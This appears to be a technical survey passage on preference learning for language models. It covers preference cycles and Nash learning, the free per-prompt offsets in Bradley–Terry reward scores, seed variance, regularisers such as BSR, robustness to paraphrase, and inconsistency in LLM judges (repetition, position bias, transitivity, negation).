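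Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two responses tie, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if some response beats every other by a majority. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. Nash learning and a Bradley–Terry fit can disagree even when there is no cycle. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 88%, A beats both alternatives, so Nash learning would always answer with A, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

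Munos and colleagues argue that mixing also reflects a divided population better. In their example, the preferences of three groups of people form a cycle. When the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the probability. If one group shrinks from 33.3% to 32.3% and the other two grow equally, the equilibrium changes to 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. A policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward would always give one response, and it would switch to a different one if the same group grew slightly instead.

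Mixing can preserve minority views when the question is a matter of opinion. But if the cycle comes from voting errors and A is the best answer, the equilibrium in the earlier example gives a worse answer 60% of the time.

In Nash-MD, the training method, the current policy writes one response and an opponent, which is a blend of the current and initial policies, writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimated probability that the first response wins, minus a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy. Playing only against the current policy can make training circle around the equilibrium. Some other methods avoid this by averaging over many past policies, which takes substantial computing resources for large language models. Munos and colleagues prove that, when the policy has a separate probability for every response, Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium of the penalized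 game at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ steps. Each step requires a second response and a comparison of the pair, unlike methods that score single responses.

On a summarization task judged by a large language model, the best version of Nash-MD beat a conventional reward-model baseline 59.8% of the time. A policy trained only against itself beat the same baseline 48.9% of the time. A policy trained only against the initial policy beat the baseline 14.8% of the time, even though it beat the initial policy 94% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that these experiments do not show that Nash learning is better, because the methods used different learned models of preference and the team did not tune them thoroughly.

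The results also contain a cycle. The reward-model baseline beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat one Nash-MD version 50.1% of the time, and that version beat the baseline 50.1% of the time. The cycle is probably noise because the margins are so small.

### How often cycles should occur

Chance alone can produce many cycles. If three responses are equally good and each majority is a coin flip, a quarter of triples are cyclic, the same rate as for a judge that picks at random. Cycles are less common when each person ranks the responses consistently. If three annotators each choose one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, their majorities form a cycle in 1 case out of 18. Liu and colleagues considered every way of dividing a population among the six rankings and found that about 6% of these divisions produce a cycle.

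Liu and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed number of annotators of three or more, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses $n$ grows. (The bound depends on the number of responses, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the probability as growing with the number of annotators.) Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

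The theorem says less about reward models than this conclusion suggests. One cycle among hundreds of responses is enough to satisfy it, even if scores predict nearly every comparison correctly. The assumptions also matter. In the theorem's more general version, each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and annotators build their rankings by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. A random annotator then prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

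$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores $\log \lambda_i$. So in the population as a whole, a scalar reward model would be exactly right. The cycles arise because a small panel of annotators is an imperfect sample of that population, and for a fixed set of responses with different weights they disappear as the panel grows. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a few people's majority votes as the population's preferences. It is not evidence that the population's own preferences are cyclic.

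### What the measured cycles mean

Xing measured the cyclic part of human votes from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties and pairs of language models with fewer than 100 non-tied votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, it averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of simulations, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of the cyclic part in the human votes ($p = 0.008$).

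But the effect was small. The best scalar fit lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, part of which was noise, compared with 0.082 bits in the 70–70–60 example. No single group of three models was clearly cyclic. The evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$). The test compares language models across many prompts, so it doesn't measure how often cycles occur among responses to one prompt.

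Xing's proposed explanation is limited attention. In this account, the log-odds for a pair are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a careful evaluator would find, $\beta$ is how much of that difference people notice, and $\eta$ is a bias towards one response, for example because of its format. A vote near 50–50 can then mean either that two responses are about equally good or that an important difference is hard to see, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

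Limited attention can explain the 60–60–88 example. A is the best response, but its advantages are hard to notice, while B's advantage over C is obvious. But limited attention alone can't reverse a majority, because $\beta$ is never negative. Without the bias $\eta$, every majority would favour the better response, so no Condorcet cycle could occur. A cycle therefore requires something like a misleading format that affects some pairs more than others.

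In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic concern that annotators often answer without a settled opinion. In two datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. They did not measure cycles, but errors that lean in one direction do not average out as more people vote.

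Cycles may also reflect real disagreement, as in the three-annotator example. Okahara and colleagues describe this as a common explanation in research on paired comparisons, where a cycle can come from mixing consistent rankings or from different skills mattering in different match-ups. In Chatbot Arena, the mixture could come from the prompts, if one language model is better at code and another at writing. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' own choices and recovers several consistent rankings from choices that look cyclic when combined. It is less clear whether individual people have cyclic preferences. Singh and Davidov cite experiments since 1969 that report cyclic choices and later work that disputes how common they are.

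These explanations call for different remedies. If a cycle is sampling noise, a scalar model correctly discards it, and the cycle should shrink with more votes. If it comes from annotators missing differences or from misleading formats, a model that preserves the cycle also preserves the error, and the cycle should shrink when annotators get more time or help. If it comes from disagreement, it should persist with more votes but disappear within groups of people who share priorities, or within one type of prompt. A model that represents cycles preserves something people want only in this last case.

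Votes alone can't distinguish limited attention from a small difference in quality, because they depend only on the product $\beta\Delta$ plus the bias. Xing suggests also recording response times. In an experiment where 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is much simpler than judging long answers, so annotation platforms would need to test whether response times are as informative for long answers.

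## What comparison losses leave free in reward scores

A reward model with one score per response can't produce preference cycles, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not fully determine the scores. Adding one constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt. If $c(x)$ is any function of the prompt and $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, then

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

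so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss on every comparison. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 2 and 1, and two answers to a legal question 0 and −1. Adding 4 to both legal scores puts them above both cooking scores without changing the loss.

Preference datasets usually compare responses to the same prompt. No chain of comparisons then connects responses to different prompts, so the reward scores for each prompt have their own free constant, or offset.

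### Where offsets cancel and where they matter

Offsets cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared, whether to rank them or pick the best of $n$, so benchmarks that test pairs of such responses can't detect them. Offsets also don't change the optimal policy in standard reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. An offset multiplies all these weights for a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

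Offsets matter when developers keep the highest-scoring responses from a whole dataset or apply one threshold to every prompt. For uses such as safety gating, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an extra calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities. But a layer whose only input is the score can't correct offsets that differ between prompts.

They can also distort ensembles, which combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that offsets make the median and minimum of several scores meaningless. For example, suppose three reward models score responses A and B as follows:

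| Reward model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.33 | 3 |

Two of the three models score A higher than B, but the median score is higher for B because the offsets place the third model's scores in the middle. The mean score is higher for A whatever the offsets are.

### Trained offsets carry information

Although the loss leaves offsets free, training still settles on particular values because one network scores every prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether these values are useful. The test used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each scored the responses, and the 30% with the highest scores were kept. The kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the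 model. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33. It fell most for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on pairwise preferences. Its offsets therefore contained information about quality that its loss did not require, probably because qualities such as relevance raise scores similarly on many prompts.

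Comparisons between prompts were also the main source of the remaining error. A better choice of how many responses to keep from each prompt, without changing the ranking of responses within any prompt, could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.035 to 0.055. These figures assume the goal is to keep the best-rated responses, but a developer choosing training data may not want that, because it favours prompts that are easy to answer well.

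### Training the offsets

Ratings can determine the offsets where comparisons cannot. Suppose a prompt has $n$ responses with scores $r_j$ and human ratings $h_j$, and let $e_j = r_j - h_j$. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

The first term on the right-hand side concerns differences within the prompt, while $(\bar r - \bar h)^2$ penalizes any gap between the prompt's average score and its average rating.

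Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with a loss term for each prompt's average rating, with the same term but the averages shuffled between prompts, and without the term. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected by the model trained on correct averages had a mean rating 0.118 higher than those selected by the model without the term, and 0.111 higher than those selected by the model with shuffled averages. The model without the term ranked slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), so a developer choosing between the two on a standard benchmark would pick the one that is worse for filtering data.

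Comparing responses to different prompts could determine the per-prompt offsets without ratings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. It also argues that cross-prompt pairs can produce better labels because the two responses tend to differ more in quality. If quality has variance $\sigma^2$ within a prompt and average quality has variance $\tau^2$ between prompts, the expected squared difference in quality is $2\sigma^2$ for responses to the same prompt and $2\sigma^2 + 2\tau^2$ for responses to different prompts. But people may disagree about what it means for a recipe to be better than a piece of legal advice.

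### Disagreement between seeds

Two reward models can give the same response very different scores and still rank all responses to each prompt identically. Differences in raw scores are therefore less informative than differences in rankings.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. On held-out preference data for summaries and assistant replies, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were used to pick the best of 16 responses, they chose different responses more than half the time. Per-prompt offsets in the scores can't explain this, because all 16 responses answered the same prompt. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement by moving the language model's responses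 away from the reward models' training data.

Newer experiments also find large differences between seeds. In the *Poolwise* experiments, retraining the same configuration changed the order of 15% to 19% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that five seeds gave a spread of only about 0.011 in the overall RewardBench 2 score, but 0.072 on questions with several equally good answers. Five runs with the same seed had a spread of 0.008 on those questions, so nearly all of the 0.072 came from the seed. The HRC preference model's lead in this category is one question, or about 0.01, which is well within the spread between seeds.

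Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models and found that their scores for the same response varied widely. The paper uses this variance to make reinforcement learning more cautious where the models disagree. But differences in offset between the models also add to the variance, so training could be too cautious on a prompt even when all ten models rank the responses identically.

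Averaging over an ensemble reduces the effect of errors that differ between models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds generalized better than ensembles that shared a pretraining seed. Both did better than single models, but neither helped when all members made the same mistake, such as rewarding a long reply that did not answer the question. Using different pretraining seeds requires pretraining several language models.

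### Centring each pair or each batch

To make offsets comparable between members of an ensemble, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on

$$\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. This makes the median usable, but it does not make scores comparable between prompts. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones both get an average near zero.

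In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the same penalty on a reward model for images and text. Benchmark results generally got worse as they raised its weight from 0 to 0.1, and they left the penalty out of their final model. The penalty pushes both scores in a pair by the same amount, so it doesn't directly change which response wins. It probably reduced accuracy by affecting the parameters that all prompts share.

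Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), from Hong and colleagues, instead centres the whole batch. Let $s_i$ be the average of the two scores in pair $i$. With $B$ pairs in a batch, the added cost is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}s_i\right)^2.$$

Despite the method's name, this formula squares the mean score rather than the sum. If $s_i$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $V$ over the population, the expected costs of the two penalties, before weighting, are:

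| Penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Each pair centred | $4\mu^2 + 4V$ |
| Random batch centred | $\mu^2 + V/B$ |

BSR therefore also shrinks differences in offset between prompts, because they contribute to $V$, but it does so only weakly. Hong and colleagues used $B = 128$ and, in most experiments, $\lambda = 0.001$. If half the pairs average 3 and half average −3, then $\mu = 0$ and $V = 9$, so the weighted penalty is about 0.00007. If every pair averages −8, the penalty is 0.064. Squaring the sum instead of the mean would multiply both terms by the same factor, so $V$ would still count for little compared with $\mu^2$. The variance term shrinks as batches grow, because it comes only from estimating the mean on a finite batch.

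### Hidden norms and the effect of BSR

Hong and colleagues proposed BSR to address overfitting, not to compare prompts. Their reward models compute a score as $r = W \cdot h$, where $h$ is the language model's final internal state and $W$ is a learned vector. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, and training can widen the gap by increasing the norm (length) of $h$. Hong and colleagues argue that these norms become too spread out, which makes scores unreliable on new data.

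BSR's gradient is the same for every score in a batch and depends on the batch mean. An extreme score therefore matters only through its effect on that mean, although the BSR paper describes the method as restraining unusually large scores. BSR may still limit norms indirectly, since a large average score requires internal states with a large component along $W$.

Other variants of the loss gave mixed support for the diagnosis. A variant that should spread the norms further did worse than the plain loss, as expected, but a variant that explicitly normalized the scores did worst of all. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm contains useful information and needs to be constrained only mildly.

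To test generalization, they trained on UltraFeedback, using an existing reward model's preferences as the correct answers. Their four settings combine familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly, converted from rank correlations in all but the top row:

| Prompts | Source of responses | Llama-3.2-3B, plain | Llama-3.2-3B, BSR | Qwen2.5-3B, plain | Qwen2.5-3B, BSR |
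|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 84.8% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New | Familiar | 84.0% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Familiar | New | 81.0% | 82.0% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| New | New | 80.5% | 81.5% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

BSR improved accuracy in every row, by at most about 1.2 points. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gains were below 0.1 points. New response sources reduced accuracy much more than new prompts did, and BSR recovered only part of that drop.

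A larger test showed a trade-off on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses. The more appealing style belongs to the worse response in the benchmark's hard cases and to the better response in its easy cases.

| $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
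| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

A stronger penalty made the reward model depend less on style, which helped when style was misleading and hurt when it was a useful clue. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that hard accuracy best predicts how well a reward model works in later training. When they used the two reward models to train a small language model, BSR raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 8.41% to 9.02% and reduced the average response length from 2,180 to 1,337. The reported 7% gain is relative and amounts to 0.61 percentage points. The plain model in both this comparison and the RM-Bench test was an existing public reward model, so other differences in training may have contributed to the results.

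BSR adds little computation because it reuses scores from training. But none of these tests checks whether scores are comparable between prompts, and BSR does not compare different wordings of the same response.

### Sensitivity to wording

The Bradley–Terry loss also has no term that penalizes giving two paraphrases different scores. *reWordBench* tests for such differences by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench. Some use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate natural variation through paraphrases, typing errors or repeated translation. The rest target particular domains, for example by renaming variables in code.

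All ten reward models tested lost accuracy when their inputs were transformed, sometimes falling below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, correct and incorrect solutions present their final answers in different formats, and swapping the formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Among the seven models that output scores, the one that was most accurate on the original inputs was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 transformations.

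Accuracy also understates how much the scores change. If a transformation raises the scores of both responses equally, their ranking stays the same, but a filter with a fixed threshold may now accept both. *reWordBench* found that some transformations barely affected accuracy but caused large changes in raw scores.

As a remedy, the team added a penalty for scoring a response $y$ differently from its paraphrase $\tilde y$. They trained on ratings $s$ instead of comparisons:

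$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

The rating term prevents collapse. The table compares accuracy before and after the transformations:

| RewardBench subset | Standard, before | Standard, after | With penalty, before | With penalty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
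| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of this reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. On Safety, accuracy with the penalty was lower both before and after the transformations. Using the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings reduced the drops less than the penalty did.

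The benefits extended to transformations absent from training. On Chat Hard, the average drop from transformations other than paraphrasing shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 to 6.4).

A simple linear model suggests why the penalty can improve robustness but reduce accuracy. Suppose a stylistic cue has variance $V$ across responses, paraphrasing changes it by a mean squared amount $D$, and its best weight for predicting ratings is $w_0$. If the cue is unrelated to the others, training minimizes $(w-w_0)^2V + \alpha w^2D$, which gives

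$$w = w_0\,\frac{V}{V+\alpha D}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a cue loses half its weight if $D$ is a tenth of $V$. This helps whenever another transformation disturbs the same cue, but it reduces accuracy if the cue helped predict ratings.

The penalty also improved the responses obtained using the reward model. The team used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a language model on those picks. A judge model preferred the results from the regularized reward model in up to 59% of cases, and in 52% to 58% when the two responses differed by at most three tokens in length. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and judged the results, so an independent judge would provide stronger evidence.

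The method requires paraphrasing every training response and running the reward model on each paraphrase, which roughly doubles the training computation. Scoring responses after training takes no more computation than before. The penalty compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding it to a Bradley–Terry loss would still leave the prompt offsets free. Paraphrasing prompts could link the offsets of different wordings of one question, but this worked less well in the team's early experiments.

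### Contrastive training of reward models

The Bradley–Terry loss is already a simple contrastive loss. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) points out the close resemblance between a preference loss and InfoNCE with one negative. If $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the scores of the positive and the negative, then

$$-\log\frac{e^{f_+}}{e^{f_+}+e^{f_-}} = -\log\sigma(f_+-f_-).$$

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) derives a similar match for preferences between sequences of an agent's actions, under extra conditions on the learned representations.

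Adding more negatives from the same prompt would not determine that prompt's offset, because the offset multiplies every term in the fraction by the same factor. Negatives from other prompts would link the offsets, but training would then treat a response to another prompt as worse even when it was excellent, unless someone had compared the two.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) instead adds a contrastive loss on the reward model's internal representations. It uses SimCSE, which encodes the same input twice with different random parts of the network switched off and treats the two results as a matching pair. One version applies this to the representation of each response, and another to the difference between the representations of the preferred and rejected responses. The resulting reward models gave steadier rewards during reinforcement learning, but this does not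 by itself show that the language model's answers improved. Because each SimCSE pair comes from identical wording, the added loss does not train the reward model to score paraphrases alike.

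## How inconsistent judge models are

Unlike a reward model's scores, a judge model's verdicts can change from one call to the next, depend on the order of the responses, or fail to fit any ranking.

### Five tests and their chance levels

The table lists five tests of a judge and how often a judge that flipped a coin would fail each one.

| Test | The judge fails if | Coin-flipping judge |
|---|---|---|
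| Repetition | an identical prompt gets a different verdict | 50% |
| Order | swapping the responses changes the winner | 50% |
| Transitivity | verdicts on three responses form a cycle | 25% |
| Grades against comparisons | the grades and the direct comparison disagree | 60% |
| Negation | the same response is both "better" and "worse" | 50% |

Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. The figure of 60% assumes random grades from 1 to 5 and a coin flip to decide the comparison, with no ties allowed. The two grades are equal a fifth of the time, which conflicts with either winner. When the grades differ, the coin flip contradicts them half the time.

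The probability that a random judge is fully transitive falls quickly as the number of responses grows. Five responses form ten pairs, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of judgments. Only $5! = 120$ of these match a ranking, so a judge that flips a coin for each pair is fully transitive 11.7% of the time.

A judge can also pass some consistency tests while ignoring the content of the responses. A judge that always picks the first response gives the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated, but prefers a different response whenever the order is swapped. If the test always shows the earlier item in a list first, this judge is also transitive, because its preferences match the order of the list.

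### Repetition and order in recent models

Developers often try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable output. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times under these conditions and found that verdicts still changed. The flip rate on Arena-Hard was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A likely cause is rounding errors on the cloud servers, which can vary with the other requests being processed at the same time, but the study did not isolate the cause.

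The changes mostly cancelled out in Gemini's leaderboard, which had the same set of top models in all ten runs. The noisier Sonnet judges' top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested repetition and order together. The table shows six of the judges it tested. MT-Bench has open-ended questions, and JudgeBench has questions with objectively correct answers.

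| Judge | Differs from its own majority verdict, MT-Bench | Changes after a swap, MT-Bench | Changes after a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.9% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B is the most consistent judge when a prompt is repeated but also the most sensitive to the order of the answers, so repeating a prompt reveals little about position bias. Consistency on repeated prompts also depends on the set-up. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed its verdict in Ayyagari's test but did so fairly often here, perhaps because the prompts and output formats differed.

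The task matters even more. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in language models' responses, swapping the order changed 27–28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 30–32% of Claude Opus 4.6's. These figures include changes from a win to a tie, since judges could declare ties. But they are so far above the 2–4% in the table that we can't assume a judge with little position bias on one benchmark will have little on another.

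The direction of position bias is often consistent. On a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which position affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice. The judge picked whichever summary was shown second in 794 of these comparisons, and whichever was shown first in only one comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 comparisons affected by position, with a much weaker preference for the second position.

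### Non-transitive verdicts on AlpacaEval

The most detailed study of cycles, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), used judges that are now old. Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 20 language models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. They averaged the judge's probability for each answer over both orders of presentation and counted a result between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

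When GPT-4-Turbo compared groups of three models, its verdicts were non-transitive on 4–8% of instructions, and the rate was highest when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23%, regardless of how much the models differed in quality. Most of these cases involved ties rather than preference cycles. Without the tie zone, the rates fell to 0.2–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the weaker judge no longer looked less consistent.

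Position bias explains this pattern. GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to pick the response in the same position in both orders, so its averages clustered near 50% and became ties. Xu and colleagues suspect that the small remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as a bias towards longer answers. A judge with a fixed bias like this ranks responses consistently, so it produces few cycles.

The order of the answers also mattered for GPT-4-Turbo. When it compared three similar models, order affected none of the three comparisons on 217 of the 805 instructions, and its preferences were non-transitive on only one of these (0.5%). They were non-transitive on 67 of the other 588 (11.4%). This doesn't prove that position bias caused the violations, because order is most likely to change the verdict when two answers are nearly equal, and near-ties can produce violations by themselves.

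When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no cycle remained among the 20 models. A cycle appeared when they showed each pair only once, in a random order. Even without cycles, the ranking still depended on the baseline, the model that all the others were compared against. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models being judged, tied with GPT-4o in direct comparisons, but it won 72% of its comparisons against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%. A leaderboard with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline would therefore rank GPT-4-Turbo above GPT-4o despite their tie. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all 20 possible baselines.

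*LFQA-HP-1M* measured cycle rates on long answers using more recent judges. GPT-4o had the lowest rate and Gemini-2.5 the highest. The task and counting method differ from AlpacaEval's, so these rates do not show that judges have become less consistent.

### Grades that contradict comparisons

In the TrustJudge experiments, Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's grades on a five-point scale contradicted its direct comparisons. They also measured how often sets of four or five responses contained at least one violation of transitivity, including violations that involve ties. These are the rates before they applied their remedy:

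| Judge | Grades contradict comparison | Violation in a set of four | Violation in a set of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 11.7% | 24.3% |

The rates for sets look high partly because a set of five contains ten triples, and one bad triple makes the whole set count as a violation. If violations were independent, GPT-4o's 24.3% would correspond to about 3% of triples, and its 11.7% for sets of four gives almost the same figure. The team also recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different winners. This turned position bias into ties, and ties caused most of the violations.

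Rounding grades to whole numbers also creates conflicts. If a judge's underlying assessments of two responses are 3.6 and 4.4, both become a 4, and a comparison that correctly favours the better one counts as a contradiction. Newer judges still contradict their own grades. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) graded each answer twice and averaged the two grades, which makes ties less likely. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most judges but still did poorly on the harder of two test sets.

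### Circular triads in decisions about people

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measured cycles in judge models' decisions where a ranking has serious consequences. The models compared pairs of households seeking homeless services and picked the more vulnerable one, or compared pairs of emergency patients and picked the more urgent case.

Cycles among three items, also called circular triads, can be counted without checking every triple. If item $i$ wins $s_i$ of its comparisons among $n$ items, the number of cyclic triples is

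$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

In a transitive triple, exactly one item beats both of the others. The sum counts these triples by their winners, and the remaining triples are cycles. With four items that win 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, $T = 4 - 2 = 2$.

Kendall and Smith introduced the coefficient of consistency in 1940. It is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of cyclic triples and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. When the number of items $n$ is large, at most about a quarter of triples can be cyclic, so $\zeta$ is close to 1 minus four times the share of triples that are cyclic, and a coin-flipping judge scores about 0. Such a judge scores higher on small sets, averaging 0.5 with four items.

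The team reported $\zeta$ between about 0.79 and 0.93. Converted to shares of cyclic triples, three of the four datasets give:

| Judge | Homeless families | Homeless youth | Emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

These are small open-weight models, which the team ran locally because the records are sensitive. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's final rankings agreed best between two runs. A judge can be fully consistent within each run without being consistent between runs. For example, a judge that picked a random ranking before each run and followed it would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be unrelated from run to run.

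Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed constant as the number of people grew. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores it should shrink, because most triples in a large set include people whose scores are far apart. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the judges' errors do not depend on the gap between people's scores as they would under that model. The experiment can't show this, because the smaller groups were random samples from the larger one. A random triple therefore had the same expected chance of being cyclic at every size, whatever caused the errors.

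### Negated questions

A consistent judge model should reverse its choice when the question changes from "which is better?" to "which is worse?". In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten models from 2024 and earlier. The models compared the coherence of summaries, the relevance of documents and the order of events in stories.

On summaries, Deepseek-chat-v2 reversed its choice correctly 84.9% of the time, but Llama-3-8B did so only 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. On documents, Phi-3-mini did so 39.4% of the time. A result below 50% suggests that a judge sometimes gives the same answer to a question and its negation.

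Llama-3-8B was nevertheless transitive on 91% of sets of five summaries, compared with 11.7% expected by chance. (The paper gives the number of possible outcomes for $K$ items as $2^K$, but the exponent should be the number of pairs.) The contrast was even starker for Llama-2-7B, which agreed with people on 57.5% of summary comparisons but was transitive on 88.3% of sets. If its errors had been independent, nearly a quarter of triples would have been cyclic. Its verdicts must have depended on something stable other than quality, such as length or position.

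### Whether written reasoning helps

Asking these models to write out their reasoning before the verdict made them less transitive in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and made no difference in the other. For Llama-3-8B on summaries, the share of transitive sets fell from 91% to 65%. The models became less sensitive to order in 17 of the 30 cases and more sensitive in the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text changes the standard from one comparison to the next. For example, the reasoning might cover accuracy when the model compares A with B, and clarity when it compares B with C.

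Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect with GPT-4-Turbo and three similar models. Written reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order, raising the number of instructions with no order effect from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of non-transitive cases from 68 to 153. Without the tie zone, non-transitive cases still rose from 23 to 47, so ties do not account for the whole increase.

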